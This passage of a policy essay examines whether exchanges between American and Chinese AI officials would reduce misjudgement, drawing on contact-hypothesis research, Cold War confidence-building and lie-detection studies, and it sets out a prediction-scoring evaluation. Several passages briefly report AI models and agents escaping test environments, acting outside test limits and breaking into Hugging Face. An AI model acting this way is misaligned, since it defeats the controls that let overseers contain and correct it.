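Many of those studies could not show whether contact had reduced prejudice or whether tolerant people had sought out contact. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed the 27 experiments they found that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. Contact still typically reduced prejudice, but the effect was much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice. No experiment had tested whether contact reduces racial or ethnic prejudice in people over 25, the age group of nearly all officials who negotiate about AI.

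Allport's conditions would be only partly present in US-China exchanges on AI. Two testing teams looking for the fault in a hacking puzzle would have equal status and a common goal, but their governments have no common goal and support the contact half-heartedly, since the American officials who run the talks also write the chip controls.

A deeper problem with applying this research to rivals is that their suspicion of each other may be justified. Jones cites the psychologist Dana Bramel's history of the contact hypothesis, which traces it to researchers who wanted to show after the Second World War that antisemitism and racism had no basis in reality. They expected contact to reduce prejudice by showing people that it was false. Allport acknowledged that this could work only where the hostility had no real basis. An American who fears that Beijing would exploit a pause in AI development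 is making a prediction about a government, and it may be correct. Reducing that suspicion may therefore not be an improvement in the way that reducing prejudice nearly always is.

### Officers who train with a foreign power

Military officers are more like the people who would take part in AI exchanges than students are, because they work for governments and often rise to influential jobs. An officer who has trained abroad may also be readier to call a foreign counterpart about a puzzling event, and incident channels depend on such calls. Between rivals, though, security services worry most about an engineer's readiness to do informal favours for the other side.

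*Does Soft Power Matter?* (Atkinson 2010) compared about 157 countries between 1980 and 2006 to test whether those that sent officers or students to the United States treated their own citizens better afterwards. Countries that took part in military exchanges were nearly 8% more likely to have a good record on rights such as free speech, movement and political participation. For civilian exchanges, the difference between high and low participation was about 2%. Neither kind of exchange had a discernible effect on torture, killings, disappearances or political imprisonment once Atkinson controlled for the level of democracy.

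Atkinson thinks military exchanges work better because officers mix closely with Americans, share a professional identity with them, and go home to positions of influence. Chinese students, by contrast, often kept to a small circle of friends, and many never went home. According to a 1991 study that Atkinson cites, about 80,000 went to America to study or do research between 1979 and 1989, and fewer than a third had returned. AI evaluators on secondment would meet Atkinson's conditions fairly well, because they share a profession with their hosts and would go back to government jobs.

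The exchanges may not have caused the improvement. Atkinson notes that the United States often bars countries with poor human rights records from its programmes, so a government that starts to liberalise may get more invitations because its record is improving. Atkinson allowed for a country's wealth, wars and level of democracy, and measured exchanges one to six years before their supposed effects. The association was strongest after one year and only about a third as strong after six. The effect may fade over time, or something other than the exchanges may explain part of the association.

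Martinez Machain (2021), in *Exporting Influence*, argues that American military training creates affinity for the United States, which can lead governments to vote with it more often at the UN General Assembly. In 2017 these programmes trained 72,245 people from 139 countries, and two-thirds of the trainees were Afghans. But voting with the United States is a measure of influence, and a government can change its vote without understanding American intentions any better.

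The Chinese government has reason to dislike this literature, because much of it praises exchanges as a way of changing other countries' governments. Atkinson quotes Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, who called them "a Trojan Horse in the Soviet Union". Kalugin was already working for the KGB when he studied at Columbia University in 1958–59. His career justifies the American fear that exchange students might be spies, and he thought the Soviet fear that they might come home with dangerous ideas had also proved right.

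Training can also have unintended effects. The United States has trained tens of thousands of foreign officers, partly to teach respect for human rights and civilian control. Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, argue that training strengthens armed forces relative to their own governments, which makes coups more likely. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* gives the example of Amadou Sanogo, a captain with American training who led a coup in Mali in 2012. The risk in any one year is small, rising from 1% to 2% for an average country, according to Fair Observer.

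Savage and Caverley do not necessarily contradict Atkinson, since more officers could come to value free speech while armies also became better able to seize power. But they show that an exchange can change participants' abilities more than their aims. The equivalent danger in AI is that a visiting engineer learns how to get more out of a model and goes home with the same loyalties.

### Why Europe's measures built little trust

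Europe's Cold War agreements are a more relevant test than student exchanges because they involved actual rivals. In *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, Hughes (2024) finds little sign that the agreements gave either side confidence in the other's good intentions, and he attributes this to three features of the system.

The two sides bargained over the rules competitively, so neither got full transparency. NATO's aims for the negotiations in 1983 included making it harder for Eastern countries to keep secrets, which gave Soviet officials some grounds for seeing the measures as a way of spying on them. Compliance could also be grudging. In 1989 there were complaints that Soviet units changed their usual names during exercises, which made it harder for observers to identify them.

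Negotiators also conflated confidence with security, so governments used the measures to assess the other side's military capabilities and paid less attention to its intentions. The rules were inflexible and did not keep up with technology that changed what counted as an immediate threat.

Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, shows why counting troops was not enough. It rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet officials may have feared it was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how worried they were. The rules of the time dealt with large troop movements, so they did not apply to the exercise, which mainly involved headquarters staff.

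All three problems could easily recur with AI. Washington and Beijing would each like to learn more about the other's AI than they reveal about their own. Talks about testing could drift towards comparing scores, because scores are easier to discuss than plans. A list of incidents that require a warning could be out of date within a year, because AI agents' capabilities change much faster than those of tanks.

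Hughes's earlier study, *Undermining a measure of confidence* (2021), found that the European rules did affect how NATO saw Moscow, but mostly when Moscow broke them. It covered NATO's reactions to Soviet and Russian exercises from 1980 to 2017. The size and make-up of an exercise rarely changed NATO's view of Moscow's intentions. Hughes likens the rules to a tripwire, since apparent breaches of their letter or spirit consistently alarmed NATO. In 1984, for example, a NATO committee noted that Moscow had given proper notice of an exercise with 60,000 troops but had invited no Western observers.

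A confidence-building measure can be useful even if it doesn't make either side friendlier, because a breach gives the other government a fairly clear sign that something is wrong. But a breach can also be accidental. If an official at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation forgot to send an agreed notice, Beijing might read more into the omission than it would have without the agreement.

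Continued distrust does not prove that the measures failed. Hughes's studies show that NATO remained suspicious of Moscow, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 suggests that much of the suspicion was justified. A programme that had convinced Western governments of Russia's good intentions in 2021 would have dangerously misled them. His later book, *Military Exercises and Threat Perception in Europe* (Hughes, 2026), treats exercises as political tools that the governments on both sides used on each other, so visitors had another reason not to take everything they saw at face value.

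Rivals can also behave more safely without trusting each other. Dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships became less common after 1972, although both navies kept preparing to fight each other.

### Judging honesty face to face

Experiments on lying give little support to the hope, held by many supporters of personal diplomacy, that officials who meet can tell whether their counterparts are sincere. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies in which more than 24,000 people had judged whether someone was lying, without special training or equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Police officers, judges and others whose work involves catching liars did no better than anyone else.

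Suppose an American official with the same ability asks a Chinese counterpart whether a laboratory has stopped training a model, and initially considers a truthful answer and a lie equally likely. If the answer seems honest, the official's confidence that it is true should rise from 50% to about 54%. If it seems dishonest, that confidence should fall to about 45%. The friendly banquet in the earlier example was slightly better evidence than this.

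Bond and DePaulo also found that people tended to believe someone they had talked to, so a face-to-face conversation may make a liar more convincing. People who badly wanted to be believed tended to look dishonest, whether or not they were lying. An honest Chinese engineer, anxious to persuade American visitors that a test was genuine, could therefore seem dishonest.

Leaders have judged rivals both well and badly after meeting them. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later German troops occupied Prague. In December 1984 Margaret Thatcher met Mikhail Gorbachev, who was not yet the Soviet leader, and declared, correctly, that they could do business together. Historians remember the striking cases, so these examples cannot show how often leaders judge correctly.

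The experiments are an imperfect guide to diplomacy because they mostly involved strangers, brief statements and low stakes. Officials who meet regularly can compare what a counterpart says with what happens months later, which does not depend on reading faces.

Better questions help people detect lies more than closer observation does. In a 2006 Swedish experiment, Maria Hartwig and colleagues had trainee police officers question people, some of whom had committed a mock theft. Some officers had been taught to ask open questions about the evidence without revealing it, then compare the answers with what they knew. They were right about 85% of the time when judging whether someone was lying, compared with about 56% for officers without this training. Visitors to an AI institute could ask how a published test was run before revealing that they had repeated it. They could not use this method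 to learn about unreleased models, because they would have nothing to compare the answers with.

### From travellers to governments

American students in Spain had chosen to go there, and nobody at home expected them to be suspicious of the country. An American official who visits a Chinese laboratory has probably read intelligence reports about China for years, and their career may depend on not appearing naive. Jervis's work suggests that one visit would have little effect on such a person. Wilson's point about restrictive countries suggests that a visit would have a large effect on some participants, such as a Chinese engineer whose whole picture of American AI comes from official media. Nobody has tested either prediction.

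Participants also select themselves, or their governments select them. Jones's comparison includes only people who had decided to go abroad, so it avoids comparing them with people who chose not to, but its results apply only to people like them. People who volunteer for AI safety exchanges are probably worried about the risks and open to cooperation. Americans who met such volunteers from China might judge them accurately but wrongly assume that the officials and executives who had stayed in Beijing were like them.

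A fall in perceived threat can also make a government's view of its rival less accurate. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing would secretly exploit a joint slowdown, and six months of friendly contact lower this to 45%. The new estimate is better if Beijing would keep its word, but if Beijing would cheat, it is worse and makes the official more likely to recommend a slowdown that leaves the United States exposed. Both cases would look like successes in a survey that measured only how threatened the official felt.

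Even an accurate belief may not affect what a state does. Wilson points out that a few hundred travellers matter to international relations only if something multiplies their influence, for example if they rise to powerful jobs or shape public opinion as journalists or teachers. He also suggests that people who liked their time abroad might go on to international careers while those who were disappointed avoided them. Nobody has followed a systematic group of former participants for long enough to find out, and those who keep in touch with researchers tend to be the enthusiasts.

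Even a participant who reaches high office may fail to change policy. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had studied at Harvard and served as Japan's naval attaché in Washington, and he knew American industry well enough to doubt that Japan could win a long war against the United States. He argued unsuccessfully against the policies that led to war, and later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Wilson's interviews with former scholarship holders suggest that they most reliably took home practical knowledge. Decades later, some were still promoting ideas they had seen abroad about surgical services, town planning or bus timetables. They were as likely to want their country to avoid something they had seen as to copy it. These were successful people who had agreed to talk, so they may not be typical. But an evaluator who has watched another country's institute decide whether to delay a model's release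 would similarly know how it made the decision, whatever the evaluator thought of the hosts.

Exchanges can also affect governments without changing the participants. When China invited an American table tennis team in 1971, the players' opinions hardly mattered. The important event was their meeting with the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, which signaled to Washington that Beijing wanted better relations. Wilson argues that such signals are strongest when an exchange begins. Ministers soon move on and leave junior staff to run it, although ending it may still be a signal.

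Governments sometimes start exchanges for reasons other than goodwill towards the other country. Britain created the Marshall Scholarships to thank the United States for its aid after the war, but only after the Foreign Office found it could not give the Americans the original manuscript of Magna Carta they seemed to want. The Chevening scholarships grew out of a fund meant to calm Commonwealth governments after Britain raised tuition fees for their students. If Washington offered Beijing a programme of AI exchanges soon after tightening its chip controls, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the offer was a sign of better relations or compensation for the controls.

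## Designing a programme and measuring its effect

If the American and Chinese governments fixed their meetings a year ahead, Chinese officials would have less reason to wonder about the timing of an American offer. Other choices are harder. Since Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue, specialists in both countries have published proposals for it, but they disagree about who should attend, what to discuss first, and whether the talks should lead to limits on AI.

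### Talking or bargaining

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because its security requires it, whatever the other did, and the two would share some information about threats and tests. He treats a binding agreement as a bonus. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, adopt this framework and rule out trades in which one government accepts a safeguard in return for something from the other.

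MacCarthy and Schonander also set out two more ambitious views, which they reject. Chris McGuire wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and put modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines in areas such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the two governments to use their September meeting to discuss "pacing", or deliberately slowing, AI development. It argued that key groups may ignore the idea until Washington or Beijing treats it as at least a possibility. At a Brookings event in October, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework. He said "the short answer is no", partly because negotiators lack the data they would need, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical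 ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

It makes sense to keep talks meant to reduce misreading separate from negotiations. In a negotiation, each side gains by exaggerating its safeguards, and an engineer who admits that a test went wrong weakens her own delegation's position. When nothing is being negotiated, though, little depends on the answers, so a government can give reassuring ones without committing itself to anything. Sheehan responds that talks can still build confidence in the other side's understanding of a risk, if not in its intentions. Understanding is hard to fake, because a delegation that has never tested whether a model deceives its evaluators will soon be unable to discuss the subject in detail. But a government that understands a risk may still choose to take it.

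### Who attends, and how often

Technical staff can tell a serious test from one done for show, and advisers to leaders can act on what they learn, but few people can do both. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap," in which companies and universities know most about advanced AI but governments make the decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include senior officials and technical experts, to avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva.

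Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, drafted with an AI called Astra, gives the most detailed timetable. The two governments would meet for two days every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, and working groups would continue in between. Bessent and He Lifeng would attend at least two of the four meetings each year. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* instead proposes adapting the format of the two countries' maritime talks, with a coordinating group, specialist subgroups and a joint review after each incident.

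The naval officers met in May and November this year. AI changes faster than ships, so quarterly meetings on AI seem about right. Monthly meetings would exhaust the few people who know enough to attend, and polite meetings mostly repeat the same evidence. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. One safeguard would be to open every meeting with a question left unanswered at the last one.

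Keeping the same delegates probably does more to help a state understand a rival than sending senior ones. A delegation of eight might include six testers who stay for at least two years and two advisers who brief a named senior official within a week of each meeting. If no senior official has agreed to receive the briefings, only the eight delegates will learn from the programme.

### What to discuss first

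Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible subjects for cooperation by feasibility and value. One group had taken part in official US-China talks under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was involved in Track 2 work on AI safety. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The first group gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Former negotiators have watched many talks fail, and people join Track 2 talks because they expect something from them, so the real chances may well lie between the two groups' estimates.

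The written proposals are just as divided. CNAS (2026) considers military AI the most tractable subject, while Xiao would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists.

| Proposal | Where to start | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control | Both countries need to get better at building AI safely |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable output | Experts can treat these as technical problems |
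| Xiao | Misuse by non-state groups | It is the clearest chance of early cooperation |
| Godek and Elmgren | Shared definitions, routine information and notices about incidents | Channels have to exist before a crisis |
| CNAS | Military AI | Neither country wants unintended escalation |
| Bishop | AI and nuclear weapons | The presidents endorsed human control in 2024 |
| Center for American Progress | Loss of control, and the pace of development | Others may wait for a signal from governments |

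The easiest subjects to discuss are less informative than some harder ones. A government that planned to exploit American restraint would still not want terrorists to make a plague, so its willingness to discuss terrorism is almost no evidence of its plans for the United States. Misuse by terrorists is still a good subject for an early meeting, because the talks might prevent some harm and the staff could get to know each other at low risk.

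Escapes from test environments would be a better subject for learning how a rival behaves. Both countries have had the problem. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, alongside American models that acted outside the intended limits of their tests. Xiao adds that an open-source Chinese model helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Each delegation could ask what the other's developers changed after an escape and whether anyone required the change, though a government that had done nothing would find the second question awkward.

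A programme needs to limit what participants share, as well as set the order of subjects. Sheehan suggests that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure either figure that precisely, but comparing the gains in safety and capability helps when deciding what to share. The Carnegie Endowment advises withholding specialist knowledge fed into models in fields such as biology, and the methods testers use to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data.

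### What each side owes, and where companies fit

Bessent said in November that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". Applied strictly, that would mean sharing nothing until the other side had something equivalent to offer. At the October event, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested a looser approach he called "selective sharing". Each government would begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, without first negotiating what the other must disclose.

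Strict matching protects a government from giving more than it gets, and officials can defend it to a suspicious legislature. But if every item had to match, neither the United States nor China could offer what it knows best. Americans have more experience testing advanced models, while Chinese regulators have spent four years registering and testing models under detailed rules, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from that experience.

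The programme could give each side the same number of visitors, days and written questions, while letting each decline a question or offer something else. A missed return visit would then be obvious. The teams could also count refusals over the year. If one had declined 18 of 20 questions and the other only four, the second would have good reason to share less.

Private laboratories are awkward participants because an engineer who knows how an American agent escaped also has a commercial interest in how a Chinese competitor tests its models. Carnegie wants Washington to work closely with developers, partly so that officials don't reveal secrets by accident, while staying alert to the companies' own interests. Godek and Elmgren would put industry representatives in the subgroups. Bishop would have companies advise governments but not negotiate for them, and Kimmel would start by inviting public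 comments, as Washington did for its trade board with China. A reasonable compromise is to admit a company's engineers only when a meeting covers that company's models.

Chinese and American experts may also fear the consequences of attending. Xiao wants them to be able to meet in third countries without worrying that doing so will make later travel harder. The two governments could promise in writing not to count participation against a visa application, although participants would be wise not to rely too heavily on that promise.

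### Keeping it running

The present détente depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. They also said that Beijing sees him as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. The AI talks are still part of the trade consultations, although The Korea Times argues that they must be kept separate from economic competition because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips".

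Separate funding would help keep the programme running. If each testing body paid its own costs from a budget approved two years ahead, the programme could not lapse when a trade fund ran out, and somebody would have to decide to end it. A fixed calendar helps similarly because holding the next meeting needs no new decision.

Xiao also proposes avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This is understandable but hard to combine with frequent meetings. With four meetings a year, a one-month pause before each would rule out new restrictions for a third of the year. Washington would be unlikely to accept that, and Beijing could cite every lapse as a reason to cancel. It would be simpler to agree that each meeting goes ahead whatever either government has done that week.

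How much to publicise the programme is a harder choice. Governments gain little by cancelling a meeting that few people know about, and staff speak more freely without an audience. But Chan thinks Beijing's "green light from the top" matters a lot, and Kimmel says signals from leaders give officials the "top-cover" they need for practical work. Secrecy is also dangerous for the participants, as American weapons scientists discovered after the Cox report. The two governments could announce the dates, institutions and subjects, keep the discussions confidential, and brief legislators from both American parties. The presidents would need to endorse the programme once a year in a sentence or two.

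### Predicting the other side's answers

The contact studies mostly measured how people felt about a foreign country. A programme meant to reduce misreading should measure whether people come to judge the other side more accurately. In a survey published in 2019, the nonprofit More in Common asked American Democrats and Republicans what the other party believed, then compared their guesses with that party's actual answers. Each side thought about 55% of the other held views it considered extreme, when the true figure was about 30%.

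Testing bodies could use the same method:

1. People who do not run the programme write 40 questions with yes-or-no answers. Staff on each side answer for their own institute and government, and a third party, such as Singapore's institute, keeps the answers sealed.
2. Staff on each side estimate the probability that the other side's answer to each question is yes.
3. The organisers draw lots among everyone eligible. Half take part in the programme. The rest wait a year, and spend some of that time reading the other side's published documents.
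4. After a year both groups predict the answers to new questions of similar difficulty, and each side supplies fresh answers, because policies may have changed.
5. The third party scores the predictions and publishes the average for each group, whatever it is.

Some questions should have answers that outsiders can check. Americans might judge whether most leading Chinese developers had published safety results with a release in the past year. Chinese staff might judge whether American law gives outside evaluators a right to enter a laboratory. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many American beliefs about China's progress mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole landscape. Organisers could therefore ask whether a ministry had met a target when most Americans have heard only that it set one.

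Policy questions are harder because staff may give the official line, and visitors could learn to predict that line perfectly without understanding anything more. It would help to add questions that events will settle, such as whether a regulator will publish a binding rule on AI agents by a certain date. Neither side can slant the answers to these questions, and they come closer to testing intentions.

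The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, is a simple way to score probability estimates. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the true answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Suppose an American gives a 70% chance that the Shanghai team has the power to block a release, but it does not. Her score is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If she had said 30%, it would be 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

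Here is an invented result for 40 American staff:

| Group (invented figures) | Score before | Score after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part (20 people) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Waited and read (20 people) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Both groups began with worse scores than someone who admitted to knowing nothing. Those who took part improved by 0.08 and those who met nobody improved by 0.03, so the estimated effect of contact is 0.05. If individual improvements had a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% range for the effect would run from about −0.01 to 0.11, which includes no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, the organisers would need about 63 people in each group. CAISI has about 60 staff, so they would have to combine several years' results or recruit from other agencies.

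The organisers should therefore expect a null result in the first year and say so beforehand. They should also say what would make them stop, such as no gain over the readers after three years of combined results. Otherwise they and any ministers who have praised the programme will be tempted to explain away a disappointing score.

The test should also record how threatened participants feel, separately from the accuracy of their predictions. The programme has worked if accuracy improves, even if fear rises. If fear falls without any improvement in accuracy, the programme may be making participants complacent. Officials who only read the participants' reports should make predictions too. If their accuracy does not improve, what the participants learned isn't reaching the people who advise leaders.

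Both governments might resist, since others could exploit a list of their mistakes. Publishing only averages reduces that risk. Chinese commentators have a particular reason to support the exercise. Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?* attributes many conflicts over AI to misunderstanding, and argues that Washington designed its restrictions without really understanding China. If so, American predictions about China should be poor, though Chinese predictions about America might be no better.

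### Illustration: a year between allies

As a hypothetical example, suppose Britain's and Japan's institutes run a joint programme for one year. Allies seldom suspect each other of planning an attack, but they can misjudge each other's competence, priorities or willingness to share.

| Step | Misreading it addresses | Information at risk | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| January meeting: compare how each sets up the same test | Taking a different score for careless work | Unpublished test questions | Shared questions appear elsewhere |
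| April meeting: describe the last advice each gave on a release | Taking silence about a model for approval | Developers' confidential results | A developer objects |
| June visits: five days in each office | Assuming that staff follow the published procedure | Unreleased models; computer security | A visitor opens a file on the closed list |
| July meeting: respond to an invented incident | Taking a slow warning for a refusal to share | Weaknesses in real systems | Someone raises a live weakness, which needs a secure channel |
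| October meeting: explain changes in remit | Taking a new name or priority for lost interest in other risks | Unannounced policy | Neither side can add to its public statements |
| April to December: a British tester works in Tokyo | Relying on the organisation chart to see who decides | Office conversations; companies' models | The hosts close meetings they had agreed to open |

Only Britain sends someone on the long posting, because the Japanese institute has about 30 staff and losing one would hurt it far more than the British one. Japan could send someone once it had money for a replacement. If a condition for stopping a step is met, the two institutes end that step and continue with the others.

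Allies should try the prediction test first. They have less to lose from a bad score, and would soon find out which questions are ambiguous or too easy. A few dozen British and Japanese staff would be too few to settle whether contact works, but enough to fix the questionnaire before anyone gives it to a rival.

### Illustration: a year between rivals

Now suppose that CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory try the same thing, with meetings in Singapore. This too is invented.

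| Step | Misreading it addresses | Information at risk | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| January meeting: how each side detects misuse by terrorists | Taking a rival's release policy for indifference to misuse | Ways of drawing dangerous knowledge out of models | Talk moves from detecting an ability to producing it |
| April meeting: who can delay a release, and when they last did | Assuming that the rival has no brakes | Names of staff, whom spies might approach | Either side offers only published texts |
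| June visits: two days each way, with files the visitors choose | Taking a polished tour for good practice, or a closed door for bad practice | Computer security; companies' data | The hosts choose the files themselves |
| July meeting: what changed after models escaped their tests | Taking an accident for an attack | Weaknesses nobody has repaired | Either side leaks the other's account to the press |
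| October meeting: what each would expect its government to do if the other slowed down | Taking a call for restraint for a trap, or a refusal for a bid for dominance | Progress on unreleased models | Either side asks for a change in chip controls in return |
| April to December: one engineer from each country works for Singapore's institute | Taking a different idea of harm for bad faith | Singapore's own tests | Either government asks its engineer for private reports |

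The subjects become harder as the year goes on. Neither side could infer much from a refusal in January, since both have innocent reasons to protect their methods. By October the advisers in each delegation have to explain what their government would do with an advantage, and they may be unable to answer. They should be free to say that nobody has decided, which might be accurate and would help officials who imagine that their rival has a settled plan.

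None of the stopping conditions concerns Taiwan, tariffs or chips, unless a delegation raises chips in a meeting, so new sanctions in May would not cancel the June visits. If either government detained a participant, the other should immediately suspend all travel and keep only online meetings and the incident channel, because no staff would volunteer to travel after that.

After twelve months, each government would have perhaps a dozen people who had met their counterparts repeatedly, but the scores would be too uncertain to prove much. The governments could repeat the programme with new participants from the waiting group and pool the results. If several rounds showed that participants gained no more than people who had stayed at home and read, the governments should drop the visits and postings, keep the officials who run the incident channel in touch with each other, and spend the rest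 of the money on translators.
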